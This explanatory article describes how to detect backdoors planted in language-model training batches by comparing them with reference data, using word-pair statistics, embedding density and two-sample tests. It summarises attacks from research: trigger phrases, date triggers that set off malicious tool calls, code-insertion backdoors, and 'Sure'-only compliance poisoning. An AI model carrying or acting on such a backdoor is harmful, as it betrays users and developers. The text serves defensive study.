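# Detecting backdoors by comparing new training batches with existing data (dataset-diff analysis)

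## What is compared with what, and what is the comparison looking for?

Dataset-diff analysis is the practice of comparing each new delivery of training data for a language model with data the developer already holds, in order to find signs that someone has planted a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen condition is present in the input. That condition is the trigger, and it can be a phrase, a date, a topic or a kind of user. What the model does when the trigger is present is the payload. One delivery of new data is a batch, and the existing data, which the developer believes to be clean, is the reference data. (Engineers also say "batch" for the handful of examples a model trains on in a single step. The stricter word for that is minibatch.)

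The comparison looks for two signs, which can both appear in a single batch. One is a trigger-response association, where a feature of prompts and a feature of responses occur together far more often than expected from chance or the reference data. The other is narrow targeting, where new records are concentrated on a small, specific kind of prompt and their responses are unusually uniform.

Dataset-diff analysis is a practice, not a single published algorithm. Practitioners borrow word-pair counts from corpus linguistics. They also draw on drift detection (monitoring whether incoming data still resembles the data a model learned from), research into finding tampered records, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a similar term, "data diffing", for the general task of describing how two datasets differ.

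### How a backdoor gets into a model

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make the text in the training data more probable. The first and largest stage, pretraining, uses documents such as web pages, books and code, and the model learns to predict each piece of a document from what precedes it. Fine-tuning comes later and uses far less data, much of it in pairs of a prompt and a response. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, describes the conventional fine-tuning setup, in which the training error counts only the model's own turns and the user's turns serve as context. The model therefore learns what to write after a given prompt, but not how to write the prompt, so a defender needs to inspect how prompts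 and responses are paired.

Suppose an office-software company trains an assistant to answer employees' questions about expenses. Most of the training answers about taxi fares tell the employee to keep the receipt. Someone tampers with a few training records so that when a question names the Harbour Street branch, the answer says no receipt is needed. The branch name is the trigger and the waived receipt is the payload. A tester who asks only about other branches will find nothing wrong.

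Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, give a formal version that fits this case. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for the right response and $\theta$ for the parameters. The clean data is a set of pairs, $D_{\text{clean}} = \{(x_i, y_i)\}$. The attacker chooses a trigger $t$, a function $g$ that applies the trigger to a prompt, and a response $y^*$ for each prompt so altered. The poisoned records, the training examples someone places in the data to create the backdoor, are then $D_{\text{poison}} = \{(g(x_j, t),\, y_j^*)\}$. The developer, who cannot tell the two sets apart, trains on their union:

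$$D = D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{poison}} = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min} \; -\!\!\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

Here $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ is the probability the model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. Every record contributes to the sum in the same way, whoever wrote it. The model can make the sum small by giving normal answers to normal prompts and the attacker's answer to prompts with the trigger. These two behaviors hardly interfere with each other because few or no clean records have the trigger in their prompts.

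Syros and colleagues measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the probability of the payload when the trigger is present, and its false-trigger rate, which is the probability of the payload when the trigger is absent. An effective backdoor has a high attack success rate and a false-trigger rate near zero, so tests on ordinary prompts tend to miss it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a simple real case. A small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one, but to agree with the wrong suggestion when the prompt starts with a short phrase. Without the phrase, its accuracy stays at about 88 percent.

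The poison fraction, the share of a dataset's records that are poisoned, can be low. Iwahana and colleagues used 200 poisoned records alongside 20,000 clean ones, or about 1 percent. The fraction can be far smaller in very large datasets, because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs seems to grow little or not at all with the size of the dataset.

Documents complicate the comparison because they aren't already divided into prompt and response. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives the example of several websites that carry a recipe for a typical Swiss dish. An attacker alters the pages to include bomb-making instructions, and a model trained on them learns to connect an innocent question about the dish with the dangerous answer. To look for such a link, a defender has to divide each document, for instance by treating a page's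 title and opening as the prompt and the rest as the response.

Some backdoors are added without changing the training data, so comparing datasets cannot find them. For example, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes model backdoors from malware in a model's files, which is code that runs when someone loads the file and for which ordinary security scanners are the first defence. A backdoored model has learned a conditional rule and runs no malicious code of its own.

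### Where new batches come from, and who might tamper with them

Developers keep training models on new data because the data the models encounter in use changes over time. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* gives the example of a network intrusion detector that starts to raise false alarms once people install new applications with unfamiliar traffic. The standard advice is to retrain such a model periodically on newly collected data, but each round of collection gives an attacker another chance to poison the data.

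How an attacker can poison a language model's training data depends on where the data comes from. A web crawl takes in pages that anyone may have written or edited. Bought and crowd-sourced data passes through suppliers and contractors. Free datasets come from whoever uploaded them, and *BadLLM-TG* (2026), a paper on repairing backdoored models, assumes a user who unknowingly downloads a poisoned one. Synthetic data can carry over flaws in the model that wrote it or in that model's instructions. Developers also often ask people which of two answers they prefer and train on the choices, and SecureLayer7's *Training data poisoning* warns that hostile raters could tilt a model's outputs this way. The warning is plausible, though SecureLayer7 is a security vendor that sells audits for this risk.

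Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note mainly about secret loyalties (hidden goals that serve one person or group), says the attacker could be an outside power with strong hacking skills, an employee of the AI company, a misaligned AI system, or some combination. Who the attacker is affects the comparison, because someone who plants web pages can reach next month's crawl but not the reference data on the company's own servers, whereas an insider may be able to reach both.

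*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft's security researchers published in November, covers post-training supply-chain attacks on coding agents, the setting where all this is now most pressing. A coding agent is a model that reads files, edits them and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Post-training is all training after pretraining, including fine-tuning, and the supply chain is the datasets and models that a developer takes from other people. The paper discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine.

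Syros and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the Microsoft account, measured this kind of threat. Their backdoored agents issued the attacker's chosen command in up to 96.2 percent of triggered cases, and some beat the clean baseline on standard benchmarks, which gives users a reason to prefer the compromised model. Such an attack is also hard to spot by reading because, as ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* points out, people can inspect code but often treat datasets and model weights as black boxes.

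Dataset-diff analysis covers only one of the two routes in Microsoft's account, the poisoned dataset, because it needs training data to compare. It can therefore protect teams that train models, but a team that downloads a poisoned checkpoint needs other tools. The victims Syros and colleagues have in mind are in this second position, since the attacker trains the model privately and publishes only the weights.

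### Records, distributions and associations

A dataset diff can mean any of three comparisons, and they can give quite different verdicts on the same batch.

A comparison by records lists the records that were added, changed or removed. It works like the "diff" tool that programmers use to compare two versions of a file. Software computes a short fingerprint of each record and matches the fingerprints across the two datasets. This is most useful when the batch is a new edition of a dataset the team already has. If the expenses data arrives in a revised edition, the list will include every question whose answer changed, and a reviewer may notice that many of them concern Harbour Street. The method is of little use for a fresh web crawl, because nearly every record counts as added and the list is nearly as long as the batch.

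The comparison also depends on a reliable record of the old data. Forethought argues that AI companies should keep a tamper-proof log of everything that goes into training, so that nobody can add unlogged data. In January 2026, it suspected that the leading companies were not yet doing this.

A comparison by distribution looks for changes in the overall mix of the data, such as more questions about travel, longer answers, or a different balance of languages. One common method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together. The distance between the average embeddings of two datasets gives a rough measure of how much the datasets differ. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* notes that such measures quantify a difference but don't describe it. Counts of individual terms are easier to interpret but may miss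 the context.

Comparing by association means looking for new pairings of a prompt feature with a response feature. This can matter even when the overall mix looks fine. In the case of the expenses assistant, suppose the reference data and the new batch each hold 10,000 records, and someone has altered the answers in 36 of the batch's records.

| Records, out of 10,000 | Reference data | New batch |
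|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the Harbour Street branch | 40 | 40 |
| Response waives the receipt | 500 | 536 |
| Both | 2 | 38 |

A comparison that takes prompts and responses separately uses only the top two rows. Questions about the branch are exactly as common as before. Waivers have risen from 5.0 to 5.4 percent of responses, but a careful analyst would not flag that, because random variation alone can easily move a count of 500 by about 40 in either direction. The bottom row counts records with both the branch and the waiver. If the two were unrelated, the batch should contain about $10{,}000 \times 0.004 \times 0.0536 \approx 2.1$ such records. It contains 38, almost eighteen times as many. Among questions about Harbour Street, the share of answers that waive the receipt has risen from 5 percent to 95 percent.

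Totals for prompts and totals for responses do not determine how the two are paired. A measure that took each prompt and response together would register the change, but the change amounts to 0.36 percent of the batch, and an ordinary summer rise in travel questions would move the same measure further. The association stands out because the number of records showing it is compared with the two expected, not with the ten thousand in the batch.

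The Harbour Street branch might really have changed its policy, in which case honest records would produce the same table. The defender can use a strong association to decide where to look, but somebody still has to find out why it is there. Building the table also required knowing which two features to count. In practice nobody knows this in advance, and with 20,000 common words on each side there are 400 million possible pairs, some of which will look striking by chance. The features may also be more than single words. According to *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers have long counted which terms occur together, but have done relatively little on finding arbitrary links between concepts in unlabelled text.

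### What a trigger can look like in the data

Different kinds of trigger leave different traces in the batch. Early attacks on language models mostly used conspicuous triggers. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists rare tokens (words or word fragments that hardly ever occur), inserted sentences and single-character changes, followed by stealthier triggers based on style, grammar or logical conditions. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a similar development and adds an odd case in which the trigger is the way one particular model paraphrases text.

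- A rare string is the easiest to find. Iwahana and colleagues tested the made-up word "BadMagic" and a long run of random letters. The reference data will normally hold no copies of such a string, so its count jumps from zero, and the same kind of response follows it every time.
- A date leaves a trace that depends on order. Daniel Vaughan's blog (2026) reports that Pallakonda and colleagues built a backdoor which set off malicious tool calls in 99.6 percent of cases once the system date reached 2026, against 0.7 percent on harmless dates. No single date has to be frequent in the data. The responses change character on one side of a cut-off, and this may show only when the defender sorts the records by date.
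- A topic or setting produces a tight group of related prompts whose responses share some addition. The security company behind AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* trained models to repair faulty code correctly and to slip in one extra, harmless line whenever the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. File paths and coding style give the kernel away, so there is no secret word to search for.
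- A writing style may consist entirely of ordinary words. Iwahana and colleagues used biblical and Shakespearean English as triggers, and also fixed sentence patterns. The trace lies in proportions, such as how often certain small words or constructions occur, and in the fact that the responses change along with them.
- A kind of user shows up, if at all, in the text around the question. Syros and colleagues found that an attacker can tie a backdoor to one harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and so reach only the people who use that product. The association is then between the response and the standing instructions or tool descriptions that precede the user's request. A defender who strips those out before comparing will throw the evidence away.

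The payload also leaves a trace, which may be easier to find than the trigger's. AISLE's extra line is the same every time, so counting repeated lines in the responses would reveal it even if nobody thought of the Linux kernel. Other payloads have no fixed wording. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* cites earlier work in which the backdoored model wrote code with security holes or gave biased accounts of a subject, and a bias can be worded differently in every response.

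### What the defender has to work with

In dataset-diff analysis, the defender has the new batch and some reference data but doesn't know the trigger or the payload. *BadLLM-TG* assumes a similar lack of knowledge. Its defender has the whole poisoned training set but doesn't know which records are poisoned, what triggers the backdoor, or what answer the attacker wants.

Other work, such as that of Iwahana and colleagues, assumes that the defender knows the payload but not the trigger. This makes the search much easier. For example, if the attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse, the defender can pull out every record in which the response complies with such a request and look for what the prompts have in common. A defender who knows neither the trigger nor the payload has to search over combinations of the two.

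The comparison also assumes that the reference data is clean. The developer believes this but doesn't know it, and if the reference data already contains the same tampering, the tampering in the batch won't look new. The reference data also has to resemble the batch in ordinary ways, such as language and subject. If a developer has only ever trained on English customer-service chats and then buys a set of Portuguese legal questions, almost every association in the new data will be absent from the old. The defender can still check whether two features occur together within the batch more often than chance would predict, but the reference data no longer helps to separate a planted link from an ordinary fact about Portuguese law.

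## How can word counts reveal a link between a trigger and a response?

A defender who knows neither the trigger nor the payload can still list thousands of candidates for each and count how often each trigger-payload pair appears in the same record. The counting takes little compute and can happen before anyone trains a model on the batch. The method has five steps.

1. Extract features from every prompt and, separately, from every response. Prompt features include words, short phrases and formatting, such as a numbered list or an odd word at the end. Response features include a refusal, a fixed sentence, a recognisable piece of code, and a positive or negative tone.
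2. For each pair of one prompt feature and one response feature, count the records that contain both, in the batch and in the reference data.
3. Turn the counts into a score.
4. Set a threshold that allows for the number of pairs tested.
5. Read the records behind the top scores.

In the second step, software can skip any pair that never occurs in the batch. There are ten billion possible pairs with 100,000 features on each side, but a record with 100 prompt features and 50 response features contains only 5,000 of them. A batch of 50,000 such records therefore contains at most 250 million different pairs.

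In a hypothetical batch of 50,000 records, 750 responses (1.5 percent) contain a sentence recommending a certain product. A certain phrase occurs in 260 prompts, and 250 of the responses to those prompts contain the sentence. If the phrase and the sentence were unrelated, we would expect about 1.5 percent of the 260 records, or 3.9, to contain both.

### Four ways to score the counts

The simplest score ignores pairs and measures how much more common a word is in the batch than in the reference data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a paper on poisoned data that survives filtering, uses a smoothed version. Write $c(w,D)$ for the number of times word $w$ occurs in dataset $D$, and $q(w,D)$ for its share of all the words there. With $B$ for the batch and $R$ for the reference data, the ratio is

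$$\text{ratio}(w) = \frac{q(w,B)}{q(w,R) + \lambda/|R|}, \qquad q(w,D) = \frac{c(w,D)}{\sum_{w'} c(w',D)}$$

Here $|R|$ is the size of the reference data, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the ratio finite when a word does not appear in that data. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $|R|$ is measured in words, a made-up word that occurs 260 times in a batch as long as the reference data scores 260.

The filter in *Phantom Transfer* removes every record that contains a word that scores above a threshold. The defender sets the threshold on separate clean data, choosing the lowest value that removes no more than an agreed share of that data. The limit holds only for data that resembles this clean data. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) aimed for a false positive rate of 10 percent but got 77.6 percent on a different clean dataset.

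The ratio can reveal new words but not new pairings. The Harbour Street branch name is no more common in the batch than before, so it scores about 1 and the filter does not flag it.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) does take account of pairs. Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks applied it to words in 1990. As *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) recounts, they found that words with a high score are usually related in meaning, such as the verb "drink" and the object "coffee". For a prompt feature $f$ and a response feature $r$,

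$$\text{PMI}(f,r) = \log_2 \frac{P(f,r)}{P(f)\,P(r)} = \log_2 \frac{N\, n_{fr}}{n_f\, n_r}$$

where $N$ is the number of records, $n_f$ and $n_r$ are the numbers that contain each feature, and $n_{fr}$ is the number that contain both. The fraction is simply the observed count divided by the count that chance predicts. In the example it is 250/3.9, or about 64, which makes 6 bits, since 64 is two to the sixth power.

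PMI overrates rare features. Suppose a word occurs in only one prompt, and the response to that prompt happens to contain the product sentence. The word's PMI is $\log_2(1/0.015)$, or 6.06 bits, so it ranks just above the planted phrase. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Competency Problems* that a strict ranking by PMI would return features that appear only once. One remedy is to divide PMI by $\log_2(1/P(f,r))$, which gives 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together. The planted phrase then scores 0.79 and the one-off word 0.39. *Organize the Web* (2025) uses this normalised version to study which topics and formats go together on web pages.

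A z-score measures the surplus of joint records against the variation that chance alone would produce:

$$z = \frac{n_{fr} - n_f\, p_r}{\sqrt{n_f\, p_r (1-p_r)}}, \qquad p_r = \frac{n_r}{N}$$

For the phrase, the surplus is 246.1 records and the denominator is 1.96, so $z$ is about 126. Unlike PMI, the z-score grows with the amount of evidence. Doubling every count multiplies $z$ by about 1.4 but leaves PMI unchanged.

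Now suppose the trigger is a topic that comes up in 2,000 prompts, and 250 of the responses contain the sentence. We would expect 30 by chance, and the scores drop.

| Prompt feature | Records | With the response feature | Chance predicts | PMI (bits) | Normalised PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted phrase | 260 | 250 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 0.79 | 126 |
| Topic | 2,000 | 250 | 30 | 3.1 | 0.40 | 40 |
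| One-off word | 1 | 1 | 0.015 | 6.1 | 0.39 | 8.1 |

The last row shows a weakness of the z-score. On a bell curve, a value of 8.1 would be rarer than one in a quadrillion, but the actual probability of this coincidence is 1.5 percent. The bell curve is a poor approximation when the expected count is far below one, so the defender should compute the exact binomial probability for rare features. The z-score also doesn't account for the reference data. Prompts that mention Python tend to get responses containing code, so that pair will have a huge $z$ in every batch.

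The fourth score, the change in conditional probability, removes such standing associations:

$$\Delta(f,r) = P_B(r \mid f) - P_R(r \mid f)$$

The change in probability is close to zero for Python and code, but 90 percentage points for the Harbour Street branch and the waived receipt. This change alone doesn't account for sample size, since a single record can take a probability from zero to 100 percent. Dividing the change by its standard error corrects for this. With 40 branch questions in each dataset, the Harbour Street change has a $z$ of about 8.

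If the trigger is made up, the reference data has no prompts containing it, so $P_R(r \mid f)$ is undefined. The defender can instead use the overall rate of the response feature in the reference data. This is often a better baseline than the batch's own rate, which the poisoned records inflate. In the worked example, 250 of the 750 product sentences come from the attacker. Without them, the rate would be about 1 percent, and the number of joint records expected by chance would be 2.6 instead of 3.9.

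A sensible search would first use the word ratio to find new strings quickly, then rank the remaining pairs by how much they changed from the reference data, and discard those whose change could be due to chance according to an exact test.

### From flawed datasets to backdoors

Researchers first used z-scores to look for flaws in untampered datasets, and later used them against attackers. Gardner and colleagues wanted tests of language understanding that a model could not pass by relying on single words. They examined SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Ideally, each word would appear with each of these three labels a third of the time. Of about 28,000 words, a very large number deviated from this by more than chance would explain. Even "for" and "to" appeared with the "neither" label more than a third of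 the time.

Their explanation implies that even a clean batch, if it is large, will contain many statistically significant associations between words and labels that nobody planted. People who write examples have small habits that make some words appear more often with one label, and this imbalance stays the same however much data they write. But a test can detect smaller imbalances as the data grows. With two equally common labels and a threshold of $z = 5$, a word that occurs 100 times must appear with one label 75 percent of the time to stand out, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5 percent.

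Models learn these associations too. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model trained on SNLI. Words with high z-scores raised the probability of their associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with words with low z-scores.

In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) treated a planted trigger as an extreme case of the same flaw. They poisoned 20 percent of the training records in four classification datasets and gave each word a z-score for its association with each label. Then they removed records containing words whose z-scores were about 18 or more standard deviations from the average word's. Because this threshold is relative to the other words in the dataset, it partly allows for ordinary links between words and labels.

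When the trigger was a set of rare words or an inserted sentence, the filter caught every poisoned record in all four datasets. When the trigger was a sentence structure rather than any particular word, the filter caught between 74 and 99.5 percent of poisoned records, evidently because the rephrasing had changed the mix of words enough for the filter to detect. The false positive rate ranged from zero to 26.5 percent. It was 24.6 percent for movie reviews when the trigger was "I watched this movie", probably because clean reviews also use those words.

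Against rare-word triggers in movie reviews, filtering by single words cut the attack success rate to 9.4 percent, while filtering by pairs of adjacent words left it at 100 percent. The trigger words appeared at random positions, so presumably no pair recurred often enough to stand out. Filtering by single words also worked when the trigger was a common word.

Removing most of the poisoned records may not stop the attack. In a dataset of news stories, He and colleagues combined word counts with counts of grammatical structures and removed about 93 percent of the records with the structural trigger, but the attack still succeeded 99.5 percent of the time. It is therefore more useful to treat a high score as a lead and look for every record that shares the pattern than to delete only the records that cross a threshold.

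Those experiments used classifiers with two or four labels. A language model's responses have no labels, so the defender has to invent some, and response features serve this purpose. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *On Trojans in Refined Language Models*, tried an intermediate case, a small language model that answers whether a movie review is positive. They ranked words by

$$\text{LLR}(w) = \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{positive})}{P(w \mid \text{negative})}$$

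Raghuram and colleagues had planted the word "Seriously" in 5 percent of the positive records without changing any answers. It had the highest score, 2.71, but the next word, which was not a trigger, scored 2.34. To tell them apart, the researchers inserted each leading candidate into negative reviews and checked whether the trained model changed its answer. "Seriously" changed far more answers than the other candidates.

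They also found that a model trained on one trigger word often responds to its synonyms. If the poisoned records use several synonyms, each word has a lower count, so the defender has to lower the threshold and check more candidates. Treating synonyms as one feature would restore the count, if the defender groups the right words.

### Allowing for ten billion tests

Suppose the defender flags every pair that has less than a 1 percent probability of arising by chance. A batch with ten billion pairs and no real associations could produce up to 100 million flags.

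The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests. To keep the probability of flagging even one pair by chance at 1 percent, a pair should be flagged only if its probability is below $0.01/10^{10}$, or $10^{-12}$. The number of tests must include pairs that never occur in the batch, because they could have occurred and some would then have looked striking.

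If a phrase is unrelated to a response feature found in 1.5 percent of records, the probability that all $k$ of its occurrences come with that feature is $0.015^k$. This is $1.1 \times 10^{-11}$ for six occurrences, which is not small enough for detection, and $1.7 \times 10^{-13}$ for seven, which is. A phrase that always comes with the feature must therefore occur at least seven times, in 0.014 percent of the batch, to be detected.

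The limit depends heavily on how common the response feature is. A cheerful tone that appears in 40 percent of responses would require 31 occurrences. The number of pairs tested matters much less, because each extra occurrence multiplies the probability by 0.015. Requiring one more occurrence would therefore let the defender test about 67 times as many pairs. Broad triggers are harder to detect. The topic that comes up in 2,000 prompts would need a joint count of about 76, compared with the 30 expected by chance.

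Seven is far fewer than the 200 poisoned records that Iwahana and colleagues used. When the trigger is a rare phrase and the payload a fixed sentence, the defender can easily rule out coincidence. If the counts for a trigger are too low to do this in one batch, the defender may still be able to do it by adding up the counts from several.

But the calculation assumes that the seven records are independent, and training data contains many copies. If a web page appears seven times in a crawl, every unusual phrase on it will seem perfectly associated with every other. The defender should remove duplicates and near-duplicates before counting, or count each group of copies once. The limit also applies only to features on the list. If the trigger is a style of writing and the list contains only words, seven records will not be enough to find it, and adding more may not help.

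### Reading the records behind a high score

The correction removes coincidences but leaves real associations that have innocent causes. *CKBP v2* (2023) introduces a dataset of everyday statements labeled plausible or implausible. It applies the test of Gardner and colleagues with the Bonferroni correction, ignoring words seen fewer than 20 times, and 83 of 3,852 words still fail. That dataset is small and has only two labels, so a search over ten billion pairs can be expected to flag a great many.

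The training data of Tülu 3, an open language model, contains two associations that nobody seems to have planted as an attack. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a search of 10,000 of its records by normalised PMI, which linked mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts with "hope" in the responses. Reading the records showed that many answers to mathematics problems contained the words "I hope it is correct". The model that wrote those answers had received a formatting instruction to include the phrase. Tülu 3 learned to use it too, and also did so on some coding questions, especially those with several parts and a named character.

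That search kept only pairs of features with dissimilar meanings. This spares the reviewer from reading obvious pairs, such as dogs and pets, but it can also hide an attack. If the trigger is a question about a company and the payload is praise for that company, the features are close in meaning and the search would drop the pair.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes the other case. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with unrequested code. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85 percent of those occurrences come from a single coding dataset. Formal wording and code became associated because of how the developers mixed their sources.

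A defender can check for this by repeating the count within each source. In a coding dataset, most responses presumably contain code whether or not the prompt says "elucidate", so the association should largely disappear. If a phrase was planted, records from the source that supplied it would still have the payload when they contain the phrase and lack it otherwise. The check works only if the developer has noted where each record came from.

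### Training replies with nothing harmful in them

Word counts do not depend on whether a response looks harmful. This matters for the backdoor described in *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, November 2025). It is called "compliance-only" because the poisoned records teach the model to agree but contain no harmful answers. Each of these records has a request that a model should refuse, followed by a single arbitrary word, and the whole reply is "Sure".

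About 50 such records, in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000, were enough to make the Llama models begin almost every reply to a triggered request with "Sure". The smaller model, with a billion parameters, went on to give harmful content about 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent without the trigger. GPT-3.5 Turbo also learned to say "Sure", but gave no harmful content after it.

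Suppose 50 of 10,000 records are poisoned, and only those 50 have "Sure" as the entire response. A filter that scans the responses for harmful content would find nothing, but counting how often the trigger and this response occur together reveals the link. If the trigger word appears in no other prompt, 0.25 records would be expected to have both by chance, and the defender finds 50. The PMI is 7.6 bits, and the probability of a coincidence is far below $10^{-12}$. If the trigger is a common word that also occurs in 450 ordinary prompts, the expected number rises to 2.5, and $z$ is still about 30. Counting only prompts that end with the word would make the link even clearer.

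Tan and colleagues similarly suggest looking for varied prompts that share the same one-word reply, and for words that recur at the beginning or end of prompts. These are proposals, so the claim that counting would expose this backdoor is inferred from the arithmetic, not from an experiment. "Sure" would be less unusual in data with many short, friendly replies. But even if it made up 5 percent of all responses, a trigger word that appeared ten times, always with that reply, would pass the corrected threshold.

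They also warn that using several different triggers would make the prompts harder to screen. Each trigger word would appear less often. But the number of replies consisting only of "Sure" would stay the same, so a comparison with the reference data could still detect the increase without identifying any trigger.

In a further experiment, the training data contained no harmful requests either. The backdoor then needed about 150 poisoned records and was weaker. The smaller Llama model gave harmful content in about 20 percent of cases with the trigger, against 5 percent without it. A content filter would find nothing in the prompts or responses, but 150 prompts would end with the same word and have the same one-word reply.

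## How are unusual groups of prompts found when no single word gives them away?

Counting words works poorly when the trigger is a subject that people can raise in many ways. Suppose the expenses assistant's next batch has 20,000 records, and in 200 of them an employee has received too much money. One was reimbursed twice, another got a hotel refund after the claim had gone through, and a third typed an extra zero. Every response advises the employee to say nothing and wait, though the wording varies. The 200 records share no distinctive word in their prompts or responses, but they mean nearly the same thing. The reference data, also 20,000 records, has only four questions about overpayments.

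A defender can look for such a group by comparing the meanings of prompts. To detect narrow targeting, the defender looks for prompts with similar meanings that are common in the new batch but rare in the reference data, then checks whether their responses are unusually alike.

### Scoring a tight group

An embedding turns each prompt into a point. For a prompt $x$ in the batch, let $d_k(x,B)$ be the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch, not counting $x$ itself, and $d_k(x,R)$ the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference data. A simple score is the ratio

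$$\rho_k(x) = \frac{d_k(x,R)}{d_k(x,B)}$$

If the two datasets are the same size and have the same mix of prompts, the ratio is close to 1. For an overpayment question with $k = 20$, the 20 nearest neighbours in the batch are all overpayment questions, the furthest at a distance of, say, 0.20. The reference data has only four overpayment questions, so the 20th neighbour there is a general question about reimbursement at a distance of 0.30, and the ratio is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5.

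Even this small ratio indicates a large difference in density, because density changes much faster than distance. If prompts in this region vary in $m$ independent ways, the batch is roughly $\rho^m$ times as dense there as the reference data. With $m = 10$, a ratio of 1.5 means the batch is about 58 times as dense, close to the true ratio of 200 to 4, or 50. When the datasets differ in size, the defender can multiply this estimate by $N_R/N_B$ or compare the batch with a random sample of the reference data of the same size.

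A harmless but unusual prompt gets a low score. For example, a lone question about a passport lost in Peru is far from everything in both datasets, so its ratio stays near 1. A group of seven prompts is missed at $k = 20$ because each prompt's 20th neighbour lies outside the group, while a very small $k$ also picks up near-duplicates. It therefore makes sense to remove duplicates and try several values of $k$.

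The defender then sorts the high-scoring prompts into clusters and measures how much the responses in each cluster vary. If $e(y_i)$ is the embedding of a response and $\bar{e}_C$ the average over the cluster $C$, the spread is

$$s(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} \lVert e(y_i) - \bar{e}_C \rVert^2$$

Narrow questions tend to get similar answers, so the right comparison is with equally tight groups of prompts in the reference data. If the answers in those groups typically have a spread of 0.30 and the overpayment answers have a spread of 0.12, the overpayment answers vary only 40% as much as their narrow subject would lead us to expect.

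*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar measure to planted backdoors. The method starts with records that already look suspicious and represents each response by its words, giving rare words more weight. It then sorts the responses into up to ten clusters and treats the loosest cluster as clean and the rest as poisoned, because poisoned responses of one type contain the same malicious output and so they group tightly.

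That rule would also treat a legitimate set of standard answers as a backdoor if that set reached the suspicious pile. Such sets are common. *Chunky Post-Training* describes how developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, each designed to teach a particular behaviour, and how some of these use narrow phrasings across otherwise diverse problems. A new dataset about a refund policy could easily have dense prompts and uniform responses. The two scores are therefore better for choosing which groups to read than for deciding which to delete.

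They can also miss poisoned records. In AISLE's experiment, the poisoned responses were different code repairs with one identical line added, and an embedding of the whole response would mostly reflect the repair. To catch this, the defender can also count how many responses in a cluster share each feature. Neither score would flag the Harbour Street records, because the batch has no more questions about the branch than the reference data, and its answers (no receipt needed) are about as uniform as the reference answers (keep the receipt). The change would show only if the defender compared the content of the batch's answers with that of reference answers to similar prompts.

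Comparing similar records can expose flaws that are invisible in a single record. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audits HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between pairs of responses. Its method flagged 8,500 records, 5.3 percent of the total, that fitted badly with similar records. A language model compared each flagged record with the similar record that contradicted it most, and confirmed a contradiction in 41 percent of cases. Filters that scored every record separately missed over 99 percent of the confirmed contradictions. This comparison favours the paper's method, because that method chose which records were checked. The confirmed contradictions were also ordinary labelling conflicts, not backdoors.

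### Why a test of the whole batch is weak

Two-sample tests are statistical methods for deciding whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. One kind trains a classifier to tell batch records from reference records, then tests it on records held back from training. If the datasets are alike, the classifier should do no better than chance.

Suppose the defender holds back 5,000 records from each dataset, and 50 of the overpayment records are among them. The best possible classifier recognises all 50 and assigns everything else to the reference data. It gets 5,050 out of 10,000 right, or 50.5 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. In general, if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch is poisoned and the rest matches the reference data, accuracy can't exceed $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$. With 1 percent of the batch poisoned, the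 defender would need 90,000 held-back records in total to put this best case three standard errors above chance.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) requires no classifier. It uses a similarity function $\kappa$ that is close to 1 for nearby embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones, and compares the average similarity within each dataset with the average similarity between them:

$$\text{MMD}^2(B,R) = \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(b,b') + \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(r,r') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(b,r)$$

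Here $b$ and $b'$ are random records from the batch, and $r$ and $r'$ from the reference data. If the batch is the reference mix plus a fraction $\varepsilon$ of poisoned records $P$, then

$$\text{MMD}^2(B,R) = \varepsilon^2\,\text{MMD}^2(P,R)$$

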